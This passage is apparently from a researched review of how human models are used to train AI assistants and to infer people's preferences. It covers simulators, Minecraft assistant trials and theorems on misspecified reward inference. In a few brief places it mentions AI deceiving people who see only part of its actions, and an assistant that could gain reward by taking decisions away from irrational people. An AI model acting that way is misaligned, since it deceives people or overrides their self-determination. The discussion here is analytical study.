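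Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The closer the agents' success rates, the larger that set must be. If one agent succeeds with 80% of people and another with 60%, about 80 independent conversations with each would give an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 65% and 60%, the same chance would require nearly 1,500 with each.

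## Which human model trains the most helpful assistant?

Developers can test a human model meant for training an assistant by training the assistant with it, giving that assistant to real people and measuring how much it helps them. This is a more direct test than measuring the human model's predictions or realism. By this standard, the best human model is the one that produces the most helpful assistant, even if another model predicts people better. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) argue for judging simulated users this way in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The drawback is that every candidate model needs its own trained assistant and its own trial with people.

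### How much a wrong model can cost

An imperfect human model can still train a good assistant. Suppose replacing the real person with the model changes any relevant assistant's expected total reward by at most d. Let A be the assistant that does best with the person, and B the one that does best with the model.

1. With the person, B earns at least what it earns with the model, minus d.
2. With the model, B earns at least as much as A, because B is the best response to the model.
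3. With the model, A earns at least what it earns with the person, minus d.

Together, these steps imply that B earns at most 2d less than A when each works with the person. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same steps in a proof about agents that cooperate with people.

For example, suppose A earns 70 points with the person and 65 with the model, while B earns 61 with the person and 66 with the model. Here d is 5. A developer who trains with the model ends up with B and loses 9 points, close to the maximum of 10.

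The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If a model overrated every assistant by 20 points, d would be 20, but the developer would still choose A. Errors do harm only when they favour one assistant over another. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops a similar idea for planning in general, treating two models as equivalent if they lead to the same value updates for the policies under consideration, even if they differ in other ways.

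### Situations missing from the recordings

The argument holds only if d is small for every assistant that training might produce, including ones that behave unlike any partner in the human recordings. A low cross-entropy on those recordings doesn't show that it is.

*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) analyses learning a model from data and then planning with it. Its bound on the loss multiplies the model's error on the data by a factor that grows when the new policy often visits situations that are rare in the data. If a situation makes up one in 1,000 recorded steps and a new assistant causes it on one step in ten, the model's mistakes there matter 100 times as much as their share of the recordings suggests. A related bound in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) includes a separate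 term for how far the new policy is from the one that collected the data. This term remains even if the model's error on the data is zero.

Training can also lead an assistant to rely on the human model's mistakes. Suppose people in the recordings rarely had to deal with misplaced blocks, and a cloned model carries on building when it meets one. An assistant trained with this clone would learn that wrong guesses do little harm, but a real person might stop work to remove every misplaced block.

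Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run the new policy, add the results to the data, refit the model and repeat. With a human model, each round requires more participants. Suh and colleagues suggest a less demanding partial remedy for chatbots, starting each simulated conversation from a real one and continuing it for only a few turns. This gives the simulator less time to drift, but it also gives the assistant less chance to learn habits whose benefits come later in the conversation, such as asking a clarifying question.

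### Eight models of a person building a house

Laidlaw and colleagues compared human models for training an assistant in their *Minecraft* house-building game. The person can see a blueprint of the house but the assistant can't, so it has to work out what to build from the person's actions. On each step, either player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain a point when a block brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose one when it takes the building further away. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, and the researchers tested the assistants on houses not used in training.

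The human data consist of 18 recorded sessions by five people. In nine sessions the person built alone. In the other nine, which provide all the evidence about how people respond to help, the same experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint.

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models:

- Two learned to build by trial and error, without human data. One used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, set up to approximate Boltzmann rationality. The other used AlphaZero, the method behind superhuman chess and Go programs.
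- Three are behaviour clones (BC), trained on the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both.
- Three use piKL, a method that adds search to a clone, with one piKL model for each of the three clones.

The table compares the models on three tests. The loss is the cross-entropy on the human recordings. The last column gives the researchers' overall judgement of how assistants trained with each kind of model performed with the other human models.

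| Human model | Loss, person alone | Loss, person with helper | House built alone in 10 minutes | Assistants trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | Worst |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | Worst |
| BC-alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 30% | In between |
| BC-with-assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 40% | In between |
| BC-combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | In between |
| piKL-alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 66% | Best |
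| piKL-with-assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 74% | Best |
| piKL-combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | Best |
| People | – | – | 80% | – |

BC-combined predicts people's actions best but builds too slowly. The PPO model builds faster than people and predicts their actions poorly. If the losses are in nats, it does worse than a model that gave equal probability to all of the game's 20,000 or more possible actions, whose loss would be about 10.

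### What search adds to imitation

The piKL method comes from Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It looks for actions that earn a high reward but penalises policies that stray far from the clone. For a single choice, one version of this trade-off has an exact solution:

P(a) = clone(a) · exp(β · v(a)) / Σ clone(b) · exp(β · v(b))

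This is the Boltzmann formula with each option weighted by the clone's probability for it. Suppose the clone gives a probability of 0.7 to standing still (value 0) and 0.3 to placing a useful block (value 1). With β = 0, the result is the clone itself. The probability of placing the block rises to 0.54 with β = 1 and to 0.90 with β = 3. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the method to the card game Hanabi and varies the balance between reward and imitation to model players of different skill.

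In *Minecraft*, piKL searches over sequences of future actions, using the clone's probabilities to decide which ones to try. This should help with building because a clone's small errors accumulate over a session, and a search that has access to the blueprint can correct for them by choosing useful actions. The same correction makes prediction worse whenever people do something less useful than what the search selects.

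A setting controls how closely the search follows the clone. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three values for piKL-combined:

| Search setting | Loss, person alone | House built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest from the clone | 2.28 | 82% |
| Middle (chosen) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Closest to the clone | 1.91 | 65% |

The middle setting was chosen partly because it matched people's building speed, so that match isn't independent evidence for the model. The closest setting is more informative because its loss is only 0.02 higher than the clone's, but it builds 65% of the house, compared with the clone's 41%. As with the clones of the artificial cook, a large difference in competence makes little difference to the prediction score.

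One result in the first table counts against piKL-combined as a training partner. Its loss exceeds BC-combined's by 0.09 when people build alone and by 0.21 when they have a helper, which is the situation an assistant will face. This is possibly because piKL plans as though the other player will do nothing, while people probably plan around a helper, for example by letting it finish a wall it has started.

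### Testing every assistant with every model

To compare the human models, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each one and tested it with all the others. Dialogue researchers call this cross-model evaluation, which *A Generative User Simulator with GPT-based Architecture and Goal State Tracking* (2022) traces to work from 2005. With a good assistant, the human model should place and break fewer blocks than it does alone, and at least as much of the house should get finished.

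The comparison also depends on a training method that works. Laidlaw and colleagues first trained assistants with PPO, using a cloned human model, and even the best built only 7% of the house. If they had used PPO for the whole comparison, all eight human models might have looked equally useless. Their method, AssistanceZero, learns to predict both the blueprint and the person's next action, then searches for helpful moves. With the same clone, its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the clone's place and break actions from 200 to 158.

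Most of the assistants trained with AssistanceZero helped most of the human models. Those trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. These results are useful evidence against training with a near-perfect builder. They are weaker evidence that piKL is better than cloning for helping real people, because six of the eight test partners derive from the same 18 sessions, and three of those six use piKL.

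The choice of test partner can change which method scores higher, as Yu and colleagues' results show. Their method, HSP, trains *Overcooked* agents with partners that have invented preferences, such as a liking for tomatoes. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, HSP averaged 107 points with cloned human partners, and its rival MEP averaged 110. With a scripted partner that kept putting dishes on the counters, HSP scored 78.5 and MEP 53.0. HSP also did significantly better than its rivals when people played in that kitchen, so in this case scores with the scripted partner were a better guide to performance with people than scores with the clones.

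### The trial with people

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the assistant trained with piKL-combined for their human study. Sixteen people each built the same house five times. The first build was practice. They did one of the other four alone, one with this assistant, one with a fine-tuned assistant and one with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants. Nobody told them who or what was helping.

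The researchers trained the fine-tuned assistant roughly as developers train chatbots before using human feedback. It first learned to predict BC-combined's actions without seeing the blueprint, then to imitate the human helper in the recordings.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness (1 to 5) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero with piKL-combined | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
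| Human expert | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

People also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the AssistanceZero assistant than they did alone. They were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, it would often remove the other wrong ones itself.

This is good evidence that piKL-combined is accurate enough to train a helpful assistant, but the study can't show that it is the best of the eight human models, because no assistant trained with any of the other seven reached real people. The fine-tuned assistant doesn't fill this gap. It differs from the chosen one in its whole training method, so its low rating says little about which human model to use. (Carroll and colleagues' earlier *Overcooked* study also took only one human model through to a trial with people.)

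The most useful addition would be an AssistanceZero assistant trained with BC-combined. If people found it just as helpful, the clone's slow building wouldn't matter much for training. But the difference might be small, and a study with 16 people could easily miss it. If the difference between each person's ratings of two assistants has a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting an average difference of 0.3 points would take about 90 people.

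### Changing only the simulator

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, compared six simulators, partly by having people talk to the systems trained with them. More recently, Suh and colleagues compared simulated users for training chatbots. They used the same small starting language model, training method and reward judges each time, so the assistants differed only in the simulated user they were trained with.

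One simulator was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model trained further on users' messages from real ChatGPT conversations. In the final test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The table compares their choices with scores out of 100 that language-model judges gave the assistants in simulated conversations.

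| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time. They saw no clear difference between the assistant trained with the role-playing user and the untrained one. A developer who tested only with the role-playing user would instead have concluded that the two trained assistants were equally good and much better than the untrained one.

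Testing with the fine-tuned user ranked the assistants in the right order, but it still put the assistant trained with role-play 12 points above the untrained one. The choice of judges may partly explain this gap, since they were the same models that supplied the reward in training. The simulated conversations also covered many subjects, while the people only did writing tasks.

Making the role-playing user more realistic helped somewhat. Suh and colleagues gave it real opening messages, and in another version varied its personality. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the assistant's win rate against the untrained one rose from 55.4% to 59.9% and 61.3%, compared with 68.4% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators also met more of the WildBench criteria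 than those trained with a prompted one. Neither paper's WildBench results involved new human participants, and Suh and colleagues' human study included only two of their trained assistants.

In this experiment, larger fine-tuned simulators predicted people's messages more accurately and also trained better assistants. The assistant trained with the largest beat the untrained assistant 75.0% of the time on WildBench, compared with 67.9% for the smallest. Larger role-playing simulators brought no significant gain. The *Minecraft* results look different because they compare models built in different ways, and adding search to the clone improved its building much more than it changed its predictions. Prediction scores may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between two clones, but a poor way to choose between a clone and a model that also plans.

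## How wrong can a human model be before it misreads what people want?

In reward inference, an error in the human model does the most harm when it is mistaken for a difference in what people want. Some large errors are harmless, and some very small ones can reverse the inferred preference.

To infer what people want from their actions, a human model must be a rule that turns any possible reward into a policy. Researchers usually use maximum likelihood, choosing the reward under which the recorded actions are most probable.

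Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a prize worth 1 that arrives immediately and a prize worth 3 that arrives five steps later. Their discount factor, the share of a reward's value that survives each step of waiting, is 0.7. The later prize is therefore worth 3 × 0.7⁵ = 0.50 to them when they choose, and with β = 1 they take it 38% of the time. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from the 38% that the later prize is worth w, where w × 0.9⁵ = 0.50, so w = 0.85. The researcher would conclude that the person values the later prize less than the immediate one, although they actually value it three times as much.

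This error does not show up in the recordings. With w = 0.85, the wrong model predicts exactly 38%, so no other model could get a lower cross-entropy on new choices of the same kind.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that wrongly assuming a person is rational can lead to worse conclusions about what they want than ignoring their behaviour. But a model that correctly represents a person's bias can learn more from them than it could from a rational person, because the mistakes people make also depend on what they want.

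### Two measures of the model's error

Hong and colleagues ask whether a nearly correct human model guarantees that the inferred reward is nearly correct. They measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. For the prizes, this is (3 − 0.85)² = 4.6. They measure the human model's error in two ways, both using KL divergence.

The weighted divergence measures how much the assumed model's policy, given the true reward, differs from the person's, averaged over the situations the person reaches. Given the true value of 3, the researcher's model predicts that the person will take the later prize 68% of the time, but the person takes it only 38% of the time, a divergence of 0.20 nats. The worst-case divergence is the largest gap in any situation under any possible reward, so a model has to be accurate in every situation and under every reward to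 score well.

Researchers can calculate the weighted divergence only if they already know what the person wants. They can therefore use it for theoretical work and in tests where the answer is known, but not to check a model on ordinary recordings.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

The first main result, Theorem 2, is pessimistic because it shows that a very small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any assumed model, any set of recordings and any threshold, however small, there is a possible person whose worst-case divergence from the model is below that threshold, but whose reward the model gets wrong by more than half the largest possible squared distance. Each recorded action is also the one this person was most likely to take.

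Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a single choice. A person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and earns a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ). The researcher wants to infer θ, also between 0 and 1. The number that earns the most rises with θ. The researcher assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, which is correct unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, the person is strongly drawn to one very narrow band of numbers, where the model's probabilities are multiplied by a billion before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

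Suppose the band is around 0.99, and the only recorded choice is 0.99. (The paper uses exactly 1, but the formula gives that number no reward for any θ below 1.) The researcher infers from this high number that θ is close to 1. Somebody who knew about the quirk would infer that θ is close to 0, because only a person with a very low θ is drawn to that band. If the band is about two trillionths wide, the person chooses a number in it once in 1,000 choices, and the divergence is only about 0.02 nats.

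This example depends on a very unlikely record. Out of 1,000 choices, about 999 would follow the ordinary pattern for a low θ, so the researcher would get roughly the right answer. The theorem takes the recorded choices as given and constructs a person whose quirks fall exactly on them. Hong and colleagues therefore consider such a failure unlikely in practice.

### When the reward error stays in proportion

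Their second main result, Theorem 3, is more hopeful:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

It holds if the true and assumed policies are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. This means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against the parameters, bends downwards everywhere by at least an amount set by c.

With unlimited data, there is a short argument for the bound, which needs the condition only for the assumed policy:

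1. Given the true reward, the assumed model's cross-entropy exceeds the person's entropy by the weighted divergence, D.
2. No reward can bring the cross-entropy below the entropy. Switching from the true reward to the best-fitting one therefore improves the score by at most D.
3. Because of the downward bend, moving a distance x away from the best-fitting reward worsens the score by at least cx²/2.
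4. The true reward is some distance x from the best-fitting one, so cx²/2 is at most D, and x² is at most 2D/c.

If the researcher considers values from 0 to 4 for the later prize, c is about 0.057 for the assumed model. The bound on the squared error is then 6.9, and the actual squared error is 4.6.

Log-concavity requires that if an action starts to become less likely as a reward parameter rises, it never becomes more likely again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition. In the middle of a three-by-three grid, going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. A person who keeps going up could have a parameter in either range, so a slight error in the model could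 make the researcher pick the wrong one.

The word "strongly" adds the requirement that choices keep responding to the reward. If the later prize could be worth as much as 20, the model would predict that a person offered that much almost always waits, and raising the value further would barely change the prediction. Extending the range from 4 to 20 cuts c to about 0.000007 and raises the bound from 6.9 to more than 50,000, even though the person and the inferred reward are the same.

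### How loose the bound is for short-sighted people

Hong and colleagues also bound the weighted divergence when the assumed model is wrong only about the discount factor:

weighted divergence ≤ 2 × actions × maximum reward × |g − h| / ((1 − g)(1 − h))

Here g is the assumed discount factor and h is the person's. With five actions, a maximum reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the bound is 50 nats. By comparison, a model that assigns equal probability to all five actions is at most 1.61 nats from any policy. With rewards between −1 and 1, the assumed model gives every action enough probability that the true divergence can't exceed about 22 nats, so the 50-nat bound doesn't narrow the range of possible values.

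When the two discount factors are close to 0.9, they must agree to within about 0.0016 before the formula guarantees anything better than uniform guessing. Theorem 3 then multiplies the result by 2/c. The formula shows that the divergence shrinks to zero as the discount factors converge, but experiments are needed to measure the errors at realistic differences.

### Experiments with simulated biases

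The first experiments use three small grids containing walls, lava, a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves go in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimate how often this happens, so they take dangerous paths to the goal. Others are short-sighted and prefer the waypoint. The researchers assume an unbiased Boltzmann model and infer the value of the goal.

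In all three grids, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. Some of that flattening was inevitable because the researchers only considered values between 1 and 4, so with a true value of 3, the error could not exceed 2.

They then used *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and inferred the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines would push them sideways, and others had stopped training early, to represent people who are still learning. The results were similar. However, each simulated learner's policy was fixed at one stage of training. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose policy changes as they learn, and points out that earlier work on inferring rewards from suboptimal people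 generally assumes a fixed policy.

These are useful known-answer tests, but each estimates only one number, so a bias can only push that estimate up or down. With many numbers to estimate, a model could also fit the same behaviour with a combination of preferences that the person doesn't have.

### The "real human policy"

Hong and colleagues also wanted to test biases they hadn't designed. They collected *Lunar Lander* games from ten people and trained a behaviour clone on the pooled data. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, and the clone's flights showed the same problem. The researchers then treated the clone as the real human policy.

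To imitate gradual progress in human modelling, they built a series of assumed models that act like the clone with probability α and like a near-optimal player otherwise. As α increased, both the divergence and the reward error fell. The results were similar when they kept the assumed model near-optimal and mixed the clone into the simulated person instead.

The fall in divergence was guaranteed. A mixture gives every action at least α times the probability that the clone gives it, so its divergence from the clone is at most −ln α. That is 0.69 nats at α = 0.5, 0.11 at α = 0.9 and zero at α = 1, where the assumed model is the clone. The experiment therefore tests models along a straight line that ends at the clone, which it treats as the true policy. It still provides some evidence, because the reward error fell before the very end of the line, which was not guaranteed.

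But real modellers don't have the right answer to mix in, and their errors can point in any direction. Suppose a pilot does nothing half the time, wherever the pad is. When they steer, they steer right with probability θ − 0.1, where θ is the pad's position from 0 to 1. The pad is at 0.7, so 60% of their steering is to the right.

| Assumed model | Pauses | Steers right with probability | Weighted divergence | Inferred position |
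|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about pauses | 10% | θ − 0.1 | 0.51 nats | 0.7 |
| Wrong about steering | 50% | θ | 0.01 nats | 0.6 |

The second model is about 45 times closer to the person's behaviour, but it gives a less accurate reward, because only the first model lets us identify the pad. The first model's errors about pauses do no harm in this example, since pauses carry no information about the pad.

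Theorem 3 in Hong and colleagues' paper gives an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. The error can rise even as the bound falls, so the theorem doesn't imply their claim that, under their assumptions, refining the human model will "monotonically improve the accuracy of the learned reward".

The experimenters also used the clone in a part of the test where they could have used data from the people directly. Calculating the divergence requires a known policy, but calculating the reward error requires only the pad's position, which they knew. They could have used several independently built models to infer that position from the ten people's own games. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes related research in which people perform tasks with known rewards so that researchers can estimate how random their choices are or what they believe about the environment.

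### Which errors leave the inferred reward intact?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which people a given model can be wrong about while still inferring, from unlimited data, a reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they make the same policies optimal, and in a strong sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

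If we model people as behaving perfectly, we have to interpret any mistake they make as what they wanted.

Boltzmann rationality does better. In the weak sense, it tolerates anyone who has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. This includes many imperfect people, but not the commuter who keeps taking the longer route. In the strong sense, the model tolerates only a wrong value of β. Suppose a guest with β = 2 values coffee 1 point more than tea. A host who assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 2 points. The host doubles every difference in value but still ranks all the options correctly.

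This guarantee holds only if the whole reward can be rescaled. In the prize example, the researcher fixed the nearer prize at 1, so assuming β = 2 for a person with β = 1 would give the later prize a value of 2.35 instead of 3, even with the right discount factor of 0.9. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong β as a rescaled reward and bounds how suboptimal the person then looks. The bound grows with the square of the relative mismatch, so it is 25 times as large for a 50% error as for a 10% error.

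Skalse and Abate also proved that the discount factor and the environment's dynamics must be exactly right to guarantee equivalence. In 2022 they expected slightly wrong values to lead to similar rewards, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is not guaranteed.

The distance between two rewards ranges from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in reverse. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Under the standard models, if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

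The reason is that people can trade rewards now for rewards later. Suppose a traveller can go straight to a destination, which is worth 0.5, or stop on the way. A researcher who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can't distinguish between these two explanations for a preference for stopping:

- Arriving at the stop earns 1, and leaving it earns nothing. The stop is worth 1.
- Arriving at the stop costs 89, and leaving it earns 100. The stop is worth −89 + 0.9 × 100 = 1.

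With a discount factor of 0.89, stopping is still better under the first reward, but under the second it is worth −89 + 0.89 × 100 = 0, so going straight is better.

An error in the dynamics has a similar effect. Suppose a player on a slippery grid presses "right" and moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both give 1 on average, but if the grid weren't slippery, pressing "right" would give −1 under the second.

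A wrong discount factor doesn't always lead to a bad assistant. Suppose a Boltzmann model with the wrong discount factor fits the person's behaviour exactly. If an assistant then plans in the same environment with the same discount factor, the two errors cancel and the assistant does what the person was most likely to do. In the prize example, it would fetch the nearer prize. That is a mistake only if the person's impatience is an error to correct rather than part of what they want. In a new environment, the errors may not cancel.

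### Small errors about people who hardly mind

Another theorem in the 2024 paper covers small errors of any kind, including those caused by estimating a policy from limited data. No model that changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee that a small enough error in the policy will lead to a small error in the inferred reward.

If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1% of the time and the model is off by 0.2 percentage points, the researcher may conclude that they slightly prefer coffee. On Skalse and Abate's scale, this is the largest possible error because the ranking is reversed. But with β = 1, the two drinks differ in value by only 0.004, so serving the wrong one hardly matters.

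The scale ignores this because it measures losses relative to the difference between the person's best and worst outcomes. This is reasonable because someone with a very low β might choose almost at random and still care a lot about the result. Researchers who know β can dismiss many of these reversals as unimportant, but without it they can't tell from the choices alone whether the person is indifferent or just bad at choosing.

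### Options the person never considered

A model that correctly describes how people choose can still misread what they want if it is wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

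If the robot reasons like the host who saw a guest take coffee, with β = 1, the purchase raises its confidence that the shopper prefers the expensive packet from 50% to 73%. Its confidence should have stayed at 50%, because the shopper noticed only that packet, so buying it is no evidence of which one they prefer.

Freedman and colleagues tested five kinds of error in simulated grids with lava and a goal. The table shows how much less reward, on average, a robot with each error earned than one that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the error helped.

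| Did the person's options include the best one? | Error in the robot's list of options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Some extra | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Some extra | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from either list, and both arrangements are equally likely, the average loss is zero. In practice, though, one error may well be more common than the other, since people often overlook options that a robot can see.

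The last row includes cases where the person picked the worst option on the robot's list. In one, the person could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter, safer ones, so it inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys. Such severe failures were rare. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, and one trial out of 24 accounts for about half of the 2.06.

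Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots a long list of possible options, which makes the last kind of error less likely. This advice has limits, because in the peanuts example the extra option misleads the robot. Teaching has a similar asymmetry. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a learner that looks for lessons in ordinary behaviour does worse than one that takes a deliberate teacher literally.

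Records of behaviour can also leave out what the person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that medical records may lack observations the doctor had, making a sensible treatment look like a mistake. Their method searches for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal.

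### Do the optimistic and pessimistic results conflict?

The two groups' results on the discount factor are both correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues' bounds imply that the reward error disappears as the assumed discount factor approaches the true one, while Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny difference can be disastrous.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
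|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A family with a unique best fit | Any reward for any move, unless restricted |
| Reward error | Distance between parameters | Difference in how policies rank |
| Wrong β | Can count as an error | Harmless if the reward can be rescaled |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Small error, if the policies are strongly log-concave | Possibly a very large error |

In the prize example, the only unknown is the value of the later prize. If the person's discount factor is 0.89 and the researcher assumes 0.9, the inferred value is 2.84 instead of 3. In the traveller example, the researcher can infer the wrong reward because they allow for a penalty of 89 followed by a gain of 100, which fits the behaviour as well as the simpler explanation. Hong and colleagues rule out such ties by assuming that the reward can be identified.

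The results also differ in scope. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which studies people who see only part of what an AI does, proves that if the reward can be identified, the inference error vanishes as the assumed model of their beliefs approaches the true one. This result applies to one person with one true reward. Skalse and Abate ask for a single margin of error that is safe for every possible reward, but for any given margin, there is always someone so close to indifferent that it is too wide.

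The remaining disagreement is about which assumptions are realistic. Skalse and Abate object that several rewards usually fit the data equally well, that the squared distance between opposite rewards can be tiny, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether strong log-concavity is common. All three objections are fair. But Skalse and Abate's own guarantees fail if even one pair of rewards is bad, and they acknowledge that ruling out contrived rewards could restore some of those guarantees.

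The optimistic results probably apply better when researchers already know what the person cares about and need to estimate only a few quantities, such as how much a passenger minds a longer journey. The pessimistic results are more relevant when a large neural network has to learn the whole reward, because it can represent many strange rewards that fit the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds that, for the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, but may cause problems in a new one.

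## Would complete knowledge of human behaviour settle which human model is true?

Complete knowledge of human behaviour would show exactly how well any model predicts people's actions. But two models that predict equally well can disagree about which actions were mistakes, and complete knowledge of behaviour would not settle that disagreement.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Anyone with such a table could calculate the KL divergence between a model and the person in any situation, without holding out data, retesting participants or training a proxy. The "easy goal inference problem" is to work out from the table any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. It is easy only in that it removes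 every practical obstacle, and Christiano wrote that it remained wide open.

### One sleeper, two explanations

Suppose someone sets an alarm for 6 a.m. every evening, intending to go for a run, and every morning switches it off and sleeps until 8. Here are two models of this person:

- The impatient runner values the run at 3 and the extra sleep at 2, but halves the value of anything that comes later. In the evening, the run counts for 1.5 and the sleep for 1, so they set the alarm. At 6 a.m. the sleep is immediate and counts for 2, while the benefits of the run are still to come and count for 1.5.
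- The over-optimistic sleeper values the sleep at 3 and the run at 2, but in the evening expects to enjoy the run twice as much as they really would. The run then seems worth 4, so they set the alarm. In the morning they judge both correctly and go back to sleep.

Both models predict the same actions. In the first, switching off the alarm is the mistake, so a helpful assistant would put the clock on the far side of the room. In the second, setting the alarm is the mistake, so a helpful assistant would suggest not setting it.

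A model can be repaired to fit other rows of the lookup table that seem to count against it. If the person says every afternoon that they wish they had got up, a defender of the second model can add that the person is over-optimistic about running in the afternoon too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves that a repair of this kind is always possible.

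They describe a person as a planner combined with a reward. The reward gives a number to each action in each situation, and the planner is a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a person if the planner, given that reward, produces the person's policy. Any reward can be part of a compatible pair, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the person's policy.

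The table shows four pairs that fit the sleeper perfectly, with what an assistant would do if it maximised the reward in each.

| Reward | Planner | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Keep everything as it is |
| −1 for whatever the person actually does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | Stop the person doing anything they normally do |
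| 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows the lookup table | Anything at all |
| The impatient runner's, with every sign reversed | The impatient runner's, but it reverses the signs again before planning | Prevent both the run and the sleep |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the first three pairs degenerate. Watching the person in more situations can't rule out any of the four, because each fits the complete lookup table.

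A cautious policy doesn't remove the risk either. Suppose that under some reward the best possible policy earns M, the worst earns m, and the assistant's policy earns x, so the assistant loses M − x compared with the best. Reversing every sign in the reward makes the best policy earn −m and the assistant's earn −x, so the assistant loses x − m. The two losses add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Both rewards are compatible with the person's behaviour, so whatever the assistant does, behaviour alone can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

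A live trial of the assistants wouldn't settle which model is true, because the lookup table already includes the sleeper's reactions to each one. If the sleeper praises the assistant that moves the clock, both models can explain the praise. Under the first, the assistant helped, and under the second, the sleeper is still too optimistic about running.

The choice of planner-reward pair also determines what counts as manipulation. Suppose someone buys a gadget after seeing a manipulative advert. On one account, they now want the gadget; on another, their wants have not changed and the advert has made them act against those wants. Mindermann and Armstrong show that the second account can be written as a planner-reward pair, so that manipulation appears as behaviour that scores badly on the person's own reward. But their formalism also has the unwelcome implication that an assistant that knew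 the right reward could achieve more of it by taking decisions away from a person who is not fully rational. They note that the formalism does not yet include ideas such as self-determination.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

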